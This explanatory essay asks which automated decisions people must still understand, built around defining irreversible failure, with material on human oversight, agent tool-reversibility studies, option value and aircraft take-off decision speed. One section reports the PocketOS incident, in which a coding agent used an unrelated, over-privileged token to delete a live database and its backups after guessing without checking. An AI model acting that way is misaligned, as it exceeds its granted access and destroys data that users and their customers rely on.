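# Where people must still understand automated decisions: criteria for irreversible failures

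## Automation and the people who supervise it

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person used to perform. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopts this definition in its design standard *Automation* (2003). The definition covers thermostats, autopilots and computer programs that write and run other programs. In most automated systems, a person is still responsible for the result and is expected to notice when something goes wrong. As machines take over more decisions, people cannot keep a working understanding of them all, so someone has to decide which ones people must still understand. The strongest candidates are decisions that can end in an irreversible failure, meaning that those responsible can neither restore the earlier state nor offer acceptable compensation within the time and means they have.

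### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers seldom automate a whole task at once. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine may do nearly everything at one stage and nothing at another. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner handles the first three stages. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects their paths and, if two paths come too close, selects a climb or a descent. On most airliners the pilot then carries out the last stage by flying the manoeuvre.

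The same paper uses a ten-point scale for how much a machine decides and does on its own. At level 1 the machine offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the person learns of it afterwards or not at all. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging a design first by its effects on the human operator (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and then by how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

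The levels-of-automation scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than as a theory. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers see in real plants. On this view, an engineer can't predict how operators will perform in an emergency from the control room's level of automation.

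### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser distinction has become standard in law and policy. A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop supervises and can stop the system, but the machine does not wait for permission. Where nobody does either, people are out of the loop. Regulators like the first arrangement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that more than forty US government policies require some human involvement in or oversight of algorithmic decisions, but they think regulators often impose such requirements carelessly. Their "MABA-MABA trap" (from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at") is the assumption that adding a person to a machine adds the person's strengths and cancels the machine's weaknesses. The combination also has problems that neither has alone.

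A supervisor's power to change a decision matters more than the label "human in the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) show this with a car's route planner. The planner may present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about stops, times and kinds of road. Chiodo and colleagues call the first version trivial monitoring because the driver can only halt the planner's answer, though a regulator might well count the driver as a human in the loop. They recognise that the power to halt can be a crucial safeguard. It also requires less skill, because the person has to recognise an error, whereas someone who must correct the machine's work needs to be about as good at the task as the machine.

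### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined whether people can supervise automated systems, focusing on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. Broadly, the operator must still monitor whether the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

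Taking over an automated process requires manual skill, which decays without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may have become inexperienced again, and will then find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong. This calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average, but their skill has declined from disuse and their workload has increased.

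Operators' knowledge of a process also fades when they stop using it. People recall more easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form that picture. An operator who is called in by an alarm and must act at once has to decide without it.

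Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was in one respect worse than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether the computer's decisions look acceptable in an area where the designer has already found human judgement inadequate.

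Good automation therefore makes it harder to keep its supervisors competent. Operators get no practice at handling failures when a system fails only once in ten years, so the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but not for faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

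The steps in Bainbridge's argument do not all have the same support. The limit on vigilance came from experiments, while the worry about the next generation was a forecast. Later studies of pilots and doctors have tested the underlying claim about lost skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to her own discipline. Human-factors engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a defect to design out, even though procedures, training and automation would hardly work without people who adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge had seen part of this when she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

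Even supervisors whose skills are intact are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. Chiodo and colleagues list it with fatigue and overload among the human causes of failed oversight. They think the risk is especially high where the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, because that role is passive.

### What agents do unattended, and why attention must be rationed

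Bainbridge's operator watched one plant, but by late 2026 one person often has several AI agents at work. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, changing files or sending messages. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that the company's agents write research code, troubleshoot computing infrastructure and monitor training runs. In October, agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, though researchers had also changed what they chose to delegate, according to company figures in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks concerned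 with running finished models. People outside laboratories and programming also delegate work to agents. About a quarter of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had handed over at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, according to estimates in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* says that the company's lawyers and recruiters now do most of their AI-assisted work through Codex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found agents that monitored computer systems, sorted urgent e-mail and placed cryptocurrency trades with little human direction, although some of the trades may have been simulations.

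Nobody can review all of this. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents would see about 17% of that activity, and one who set aside two hours would see about 4%. The amount is also growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures usage by price rather than hours, and running time may not rise as fast, but if running time doubled even once, the full-time watcher would see less than 9%.

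Nobody has to watch agents in real time, since they spend part of their time waiting for other programs to finish, and a person can read a summary of an hour's work in a minute. But a person who reads summaries no longer reviews every action and depends on whatever produced the summary to have picked out the right ones. Having a second machine do the checking has the same drawback, which Bainbridge raised when she asked who would notice that an alarm had failed.

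Users have already begun to limit how much they check. Anthropic studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and intervened when needed. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving everything. That seems right for software, since a programmer can usually go back to an earlier version of the code. The same habit is much riskier where the first visible sign of trouble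 comes after the damage, and the figures don't show how well it would work there because they come almost entirely from software work.

An organisation has to choose where to keep human attention and human skill, and skill takes longer to rebuild once lost. If it chose by how often a machine errs, it would assign people to the frequent mistakes, many of which are easy to repair and useful to learn from. An irreversible failure allows no second attempt, so people must already have the understanding they need to prevent it.

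### Three fields with longer experience

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have been choosing for decades where people must understand automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples of regulating how people and machines work together.

The problem is hardest in aviation, because a crew cannot switch off an aircraft in the air, and someone has to keep it flying when the automation fails. Aviation authorities have therefore written requirements for how automation should support its human users, and investigators have published detailed accounts of accidents in which it did not. AI agents have no such long record of failures. Axios reports that ordinary users began letting agents operate freely on their desktops, calendars and files only at the start of 2026, so there is less than a year of wide use to learn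 from.

Nuclear engineers have had to decide which emergencies to leave to people. Bainbridge used the pressurised-water reactor as her example of a process that can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response. She held that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When failures develop more slowly, operators can gain time through well-rehearsed manual actions. Engineers can sort emergencies this way because they can use physics to calculate how quickly a reactor core heats up once cooling stops. There are no comparable equations for calculating the time between an AI agent's first wrong step and the harm that follows.

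Medicine offers the most experience with machines that advise. Hospitals use AI to look for bleeding in the brain or early signs of sepsis, but a clinician decides what to do and does it. Medicine is also the closest of these fields to AI in what its practitioners don't know. Doctors often cannot work out from first principles how a patient will respond, so they have to rely on trials. But a trial is informative only while the thing being tested stays the same. Medical devices change slowly, partly because regulators review major modifications, whereas the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, according to The Rundown AI. A careful trial of the agents researchers used in spring would have been weak evidence about the ones they were using by autumn.

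## What makes a failure irreversible

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea of irreversible change and found that about three quarters did not explicitly define it. Specialists may manage with a shared, unwritten definition, but an organisation that requires human understanding only where failures are irreversible needs a written one. Under a loose definition, its staff could apply the requirement to almost every action, or almost none.

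### The definition in automated planning

The most exact definition comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state is the set of facts true at a given point. An action can be taken only when its preconditions hold, and its effects add some facts and remove others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if a sequence of other actions, called a reverse plan, can undo all its effects and restore the original state. An action without a reverse plan may lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

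Let a[s] be the state that results from taking action a in state s. The action is "uniformly reversible" over a set of states S if the same sequence of actions, π, leads from a[s] back to s for every state s in S where a is possible.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on S, the set of starting states considered. One example in the paper has a single fact, an action that removes it and an action that adds it. Suppose the fact is that a lamp is lit, that "off" works only when the lamp is lit, and that "on" works at any time. Pressing "off" is reversible because pressing "on" lights the lamp again. Pressing "on" is not uniformly reversible over all states, because the lamp may have been dark or already lit beforehand, and no single sequence of actions leads back to both starting points. If S contains only states in which the lamp is dark, pressing "on" becomes reversible, because pressing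 "off" always restores the starting state.

An action that leads from several different states to the same one destroys information needed to undo it. Overwriting a file does this, because many different old versions could have preceded the same new one. A saved copy supplies the missing information, so the same command can be reversible on a computer that keeps copies and irreversible on one that doesn't.

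Finding out whether an action is reversible can be hard even in a fully described world. Faber and his co-authors note that the question is NP-complete for reverse plans of moderate length, so the search can take very long as the number of facts and actions grows.

### By whom, by when, at what cost, and who judges

A planner's model has a single actor and leaves out time limits and financial costs. In an organisation, whether an action can be undone depends first on who is trying to undo it. A bank may be able to recall a transfer that its customer cannot. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November study of actions that AI agents take, assesses each action relative to a "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are being considered.

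Whether a failure is irreversible can also depend on the timescale. Buhr and colleagues found two uses of "irreversible" in environmental science. Some authors use it categorically, for changes that can never be reversed, such as the extinction of a species. Others use it relative to a timescale, so a change may be irreversible within a human lifetime but reversible over a longer period. Two influential climate papers in the review distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. For automated decisions, the relevant period may be minutes or days. If a hospital loses its patients' records and recovers them a week later, it will still have treated patients without them during that week.

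Reversibility may also depend on cost. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, because people can often return developed land to its original condition and the question is how much they would have to pay. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents and counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but its cost is "prohibitive". What counts as prohibitive depends on who pays, since a bill that a large company would hardly notice could put a small one out of business.

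Someone also has to judge whether the restored state is close enough to the old one. For example, supporters of deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes in the brain, have called it reversible because surgeons can remove the system. But as BMJ's *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery* (2019) explains, critics point to evidence that some of its effects are permanent, so removing the device may not return the patient to their earlier condition. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if what can be done is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Whoever made the mistake has an interest in finding the remedy sufficient, so the judgement should belong to the people who bear the loss, or to a court or regulator acting for them.

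The earlier definition of an irreversible failure covers all four points. It refers to those responsible and to the time and means they have, and compensation is acceptable only if the people harmed could reasonably accept it. The definition is deliberately relative, so the same event can be an irreversible failure for an organisation without backups and an inconvenience for one with them.

### Undoing and compensating

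In computing, the idea that compensation can stand in for restoration comes from databases. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, so if one step fails, the system undoes the earlier ones. The system may therefore have to keep other users away from the affected records until the transaction ends, which is impractical when the work takes hours. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long piece of work divided into short transactions, each paired with another that compensates for it. If a travel system has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Other users may have seen the bookings in the meantime, and the airline may keep a fee, so the saga ends in an acceptable state that may differ from the original.

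Zhai and colleagues apply this pattern to AI agents. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has a remedy that leaves the world in an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has neither, as when someone deletes the only copy of some data. The paper's main theoretical result follows almost directly from these definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning method can avoid the need for compensation. If the conflicting action was irreversible, no method can give the user everything they asked for. A more capable model cannot reverse a payment that has settled. Only changing the tools or the order of work helps, for instance by adding a way to cancel or leaving the irreversible step until last.

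These classes describe actions, and an irreversible action is not in itself a failure. For example, people want payments to settle. An action's class indicates what its owners could do if it turned out to be a mistake.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sharp classes with a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse can score 1, a compensable action scores less in proportion to what compensation fails to recover, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. That works for irreversible steps, since one is enough to rule out full recovery, but it doesn't count losses that add up across steps. Ten cancellations that each forfeit a tenth of the price score 0.9 together, the same as a single cancellation.

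### Five classes for the tools agents use

Waghmare and Sufi's study is the most detailed attempt so far to apply such classes to the tools agents use. It assigns one of five classes to each of 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Viewing edits that a programmer is about to record |
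| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen | Recording edits in a version-control system |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an accepted equivalent | Creating a database table |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Taking edits off the list waiting to be recorded |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Running a command that changes database rows |

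The class "hard to recover" includes both reversible and irreversible failures. A failure in this class was reversible if outside help restored the earlier state in time, but it may have been irreversible if help came too late or never came.

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal must be able to restore it alone, using access it already has. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past actions may meet only the first requirement, so an organisation with excellent logs can still be unable to restore the earlier state exactly.

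Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance. By these draft labels, 333 of the tools (62%) have no outside effect. Of the 203 that do, 115 (57%) are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi present these numbers as a description of their catalogue. The numbers don't measure how often agents use each tool or whether each label is right.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases (51%), were higher in 67 and lower in six. The 51% does not estimate the labels' accuracy, because nothing shows that the ratings were closer to the truth. Sufi was a co-author and the only person who rated the tools, and 139 of the ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. At least one AI proposal wrongly treated a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool could write to a file.

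The sample was also unrepresentative by design, because it included every tool in the two smallest classes, R1 and R2, where matches were rare. Weighting each class by its share of the whole catalogue raises the match rate to about 74%. That figure is no better as a measure of accuracy, but the increase shows how much the rate depends on the sample.

Agreement varied widely by class. Sufi's ratings matched 30 of the 34 labels for irreversible tools and 28 of the 34 for tools with no effect, but only one of the 31 for restorable tools. Sufi rated fifteen of the other restorable tools compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi attribute differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders had observed the change and who could carry out the recovery. A tool's description often specifies neither, so two careful people could classify the same tool differently.

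### When undoing erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when somebody else edits a file after an agent does. They applied an agent's edit to a text file, added a later edit to stand in for a colleague's work, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state and erased the colleague's work in every trial. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since. A third method merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's if the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

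Trying to undo an agent's action can remove work that other people did afterward. In one case, an agent created a database table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the user's row. In a version-control system, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's later contribution from the official history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

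These small, artificial cases were chosen to test particular claims. They show that such losses can occur, but not how often. The edits also happened one after another, whereas people and agents in a busy organisation may write at the same time.

Even so, the experiments reveal a weakness in the planning definition. Deleting the table counted as a successful reverse plan because it restored the original state, yet it did new damage. For a definition of failure, "the earlier state" has to mean the things that the mistake damaged. Restoration succeeds if it repairs those things and preserves the legitimate work others have done since. By this standard, an action can become harder to reverse because other people keep working.

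The tests also show that an action's name does not determine whether it can be undone. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of them. A command that changed database rows was labeled "irreversible", but the researchers could restore the old values if they had saved them beforehand.

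### A file, a message and a death

The standard example of a reversible mistake is deleting a file that has a backup. The deletion is reversible if the backup is recent, the people responsible can reach it, and they can restore it before anyone needs the file. Any work done since the last backup is still lost. A backup on the same disk as the original may be lost along with it.

Messages are harder to classify, and the sources disagree about them. Zhai and colleagues call a sent e-mail compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper about agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipient may already know what it said. Whether a correction is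 enough depends on the error. A second message can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't make a patient's employer forget a diagnosis, and an apology is unlikely to satisfy the patient. The same tool can send both kinds of message, so anyone classifying it has to look at the content and the recipient.

The word "irreversible" is ambiguous even when applied to death. Cole, in *The reversibility of death*, argues that medical definitions based on irreversible loss of brain function allow a weak reading, in which nobody present can restore the function, and a strong one, in which nobody ever could. Cole objects to definitions that rely on the weak reading for certainty and on the strong one to release people from moral obligations. An irreversible failure needs only the weak reading, since it concerns what the people responsible can do. A cardiac arrest that may be reversible beside a defibrillator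 may be fatal on a remote road. Death fails the compensation part of the definition as well as the restoration part, because courts can award money to relatives but the patient, who suffered the main loss, cannot receive it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for tests. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In an unrelated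 file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, but which turned out to permit any operation. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

More than 30 hours later, according to Crane, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The latest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

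Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this, and that the restoration took about 30 minutes once the two men were in contact on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation, which is that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

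So the loss of the database was not an irreversible failure, although it looked like one for about two days. Crane could not restore the data himself, but Railway could. The disruption to the rental firms on Saturday morning could not be undone, but it was probably a compensable failure, since its main effects were lost trade and extra work, which money can largely make up for. Crane had also put the three-month-old backup into service and begun adding rebuilt records to it. Simply replacing it with Friday's database would have erased those records, just as restoring the saved file erased the colleague's edit in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

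The recovery is a poor guide to how PocketOS should have classed the command beforehand, because it depended on copies that Crane did not know about and engineers he had no power to direct. Anyone with only his information would have been right to treat the deletion as irreversible. An organisation should class commands in advance by the recoveries it has arranged and tested, because it cannot count on a supplier having an extra copy.

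The case also shows that a small design choice can determine whether an action is reversible. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's control panel, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could cancel the deletion during that time. The older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway added the same delay to that interface after the incident.

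### Option value

Economists have explained why a decision-maker should treat an irreversible action differently even when its average result looks good. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging when the authorities cannot yet assess the costs and benefits. In Sunstein's account of their argument, it is worth paying something to wait for better information, because logging can be postponed but not undone. The value of keeping that choice open is called the option value. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

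A small example shows the size of the effect. An action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 otherwise. For a cost of 1, the decision-maker can wait and learn which case holds, and then act only if the result will be good. The choices are worth:

- acting now, with no way back: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4;
- waiting to learn: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7;
- acting now, if a bad result could be undone for 2: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

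Acting now has a positive average result in every version, so someone who looked only at the average would go ahead. That person gives up 3 by not waiting if the action cannot be undone. If it can be undone with little loss, waiting is a mistake, because it loses 1 and saves only 0.4.

The same calculation shows how reliable the action must be to justify not waiting. If the probability of a good result is p, acting now is worth 30p − 20 when the action is irreversible, and waiting is worth 10p − 1, so waiting is better unless p is above 0.95. If a bad result can be undone at a loss of 2, acting now is worth 12p − 2, which is better than waiting when p is above 0.5. An agent that is right 80% of the time on both versions of this task is therefore reliable enough to act alone on the reversible one but not on the irreversible one.

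The advantage of undoing disappears if the undo is unreliable. Suppose it fails with probability q, and that when it fails the decision-maker loses 20 in addition to the 2 spent on the attempt. Acting now is then worth 7.6 − 4q, which is less than the value of waiting if q is above 0.15. A recovery procedure that nobody has tried could easily fail that often.

Waiting has option value only if it also brings information. Sunstein quotes Fisher's later list of the conditions for option value: the future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. If nothing will be learned, waiting in this example only costs 1. The PocketOS deletion met all three conditions, as far as anyone at the company could tell. In its written reply to Crane, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment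 and had not checked. Reading the hosting company's documentation or asking Crane would have taken minutes. Railway's 48-hour delay instead lets the customer act at once and makes the bad result easy to undo.

### The objection that every act is irreversible

Sunstein raises an objection that threatens the distinction between reversible and irreversible failures: every loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A couple who marry and divorce will always have been married. No act can be undone if it is described narrowly enough, with its exact time and circumstances. An agent that edits a file and then restores it has still made the edit and used electricity.

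Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. In the thermodynamic sense, a cup of tea going cold is irreversible. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means, more narrowly, that the kidney will not recover a function the patient needs. This distinction partly answers the objection that nearly everything is irreversible, because that objection applies the thermodynamic sense to discussions that use another.

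An irreversible loss matters for a decision when the thing lost is valuable and hard to replace. Spiekermann's *Irreversible Loss* (2022) rejects the claim that the notion of irreversible loss is empty and gives reasons to avoid some irreversible losses: doing so keeps options open under uncertainty, we care that certain goods outlive us, and we have duties to future generations. Sunstein points out that some losses are different in kind from money. People who mourn an extinct species do not think that any payment, however large, would replace it. This is why it matters whether compensation is acceptable at all, and not only whether the amount matches the loss.

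A drawback of this reply is that it makes irreversibility partly a matter of values, and people will disagree about which things are hard to replace. The reply also implies that permanence alone does not justify special care. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but usually unimportant. Severity, or how much harm a failure would do, is a separate question with its own scales.

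### Irreversible delay

Failing to act can also be irreversible. In climate policy, Sunstein notes, emissions may do permanent damage, but money invested in reducing them cannot be fully recovered either. He speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and concludes that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. Always favouring waiting means assuming that the present state is safe, which may be false.

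In the numerical example, waiting was worth 7 because the delay subtracted only 1. If the delay subtracted more than 4, acting at once would be better, even with no way to undo a bad result. For example, an agent monitoring a company's network might find an intruder copying customer records at night. Disconnecting the server could interrupt work that the company can make up the next day. If the agent waits until morning for permission, the intruder will have the records, and the company can't undo that.

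## The last moment at which a person can still act

Waiting for a person is useful only up to a certain moment, often well before any harm occurs. Suppose an AI agent has scheduled an old database for deletion at 17:00, and nobody has another copy. At 16:40 a monitoring program sends an alert that a booking service still uses it. The harm will come the next morning, when customers arrive and the firm has no record of them. But the point of no return, the last moment when any available action can still prevent the irreversible outcome, is 17:00. An engineer who needs eight minutes to confirm the alert and two to cancel the deletion has to begin by 16:50.

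The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point of no return, which here is 20 minutes. A person can be relied on to prevent the failure only if:

intervention window > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + margin

If the engineer sees the alert after five minutes, noticing, diagnosing and acting take 15 minutes in total, leaving five minutes to spare. "Time to act" means the time needed to start the remedy. A slow remedy, such as pumping water into a reactor, moves the point of no return earlier because it must start soon enough to finish in time.

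A manager who measured from the alert to the harm would count about sixteen hours and see no urgency. Average response times can also mislead. If engineers usually see an alert within five minutes but take 15 minutes to see one in ten, the total for that one is 25 minutes, which is too late to save the database. A nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS leaves too little time to act, even for someone who is watching.

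### V1, the speed by which a stop must have begun

Airline crews face this problem on every take-off. As the aircraft accelerates, it uses up runway until it can no longer stop before the end. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for airline pilots, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway, under the conditions the regulations assume. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue the take-off after an engine failure and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

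Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", which the FAA considers misleading. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will start braking above it. On a runway with no length to spare, an overrun is then virtually certain.

Runway length, weight and braking determine V1. A heavier aircraft takes longer to stop, so on a given runway it must begin stopping at a lower speed. But it also needs more speed before it can lose an engine and still get airborne in the distance left. Raising V1 therefore reduces the maximum weight at which the aircraft can stop and increases the maximum weight at which it can continue. The two limits are equal at one value of V1, which allows the heaviest take-off from that runway. Crews typically get that value from a chart, a computer or their airline's dispatchers.

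The calculation assumes maximum wheel braking, raised speedbrakes (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) and, in most cases, no reverse thrust. The basic tests use a smooth, dry runway, so water or ice can lengthen the real stopping distance. A 10-knot tailwind adds 10 knots to the speed over the ground, which also lengthens the stop.

Most flights take off below the limit weight, so their true point of no return is somewhat later than V1, but few airlines give crews the figures to work out how much later. The FAA therefore advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain. Pilots lose some usable time but don't have to recalculate the limit at 140 knots (about 260 km/h). The advice is sensible, since most overruns happened on runways that were longer than the aircraft's weight required.

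### Why the default changes from stop to go

A crew that stops correctly below V1 has enough runway, but above V1 it is usually safer to continue. The rules require the aircraft to be able to climb away with one engine failed. With all engines working, even an aircraft at the limit weight will cross the end of the runway at about 150 feet. The FAA and its industry partners reviewed the accident records and found virtually no commercial flight in which the crew chose to continue the take-off and the aircraft could not complete it.

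The default changes in stages as the aircraft accelerates. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, describes the usual airline policy. Up to about 80 or 100 knots, crews stop for any fault. From there to V1, they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling. Above V1, they stop only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Most modern aircraft suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they are well into the climb, so that a trivial fault does not prompt a dangerous stop. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, Airbus recommends continuing if a single tyre fails when the aircraft is within 20 knots of V1 and there is no sign of other damage.

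These policies leave the crew little to work out during the take-off, which is necessary because the time allowed is very short. The certified stopping distance allows at least one second between an engine failure and V1 for the pilot to recognise the failure. It also includes allowances after V1, typically worth 400 to 600 feet of runway, but the FAA stresses that these are for moving the controls, not for deciding whether to stop.

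Pilots often take longer than a second to react. Van Es cites a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed unexpectedly just before V1. In 14% of cases, at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure, and in 35%, at least two seconds passed between the call and the pilot's reaction. In five real accidents, pilots took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising a problem, and in four of them they took more than two.

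An airliner gains 3 to 6 knots every second as it nears V1, the last speed at which the crew can safely begin stopping. If the crew takes three seconds to respond, the problem must appear at least 9 to 18 knots below V1 for them to begin stopping in time. If it appears at 80 knots and V1 is 140, they have 10 to 20 seconds, which is easily enough.

### What the records of rejected take-offs show

Crews rarely reject a take-off, and when they do, it is usually at low speed. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides from the UN's aviation agency, reports that 76% of rejected take-offs began at 80 knots or less, 18% between 80 and 100, 4% between 100 and 120, and 2% above 120. The overruns came mainly from take-offs rejected above 120 knots.

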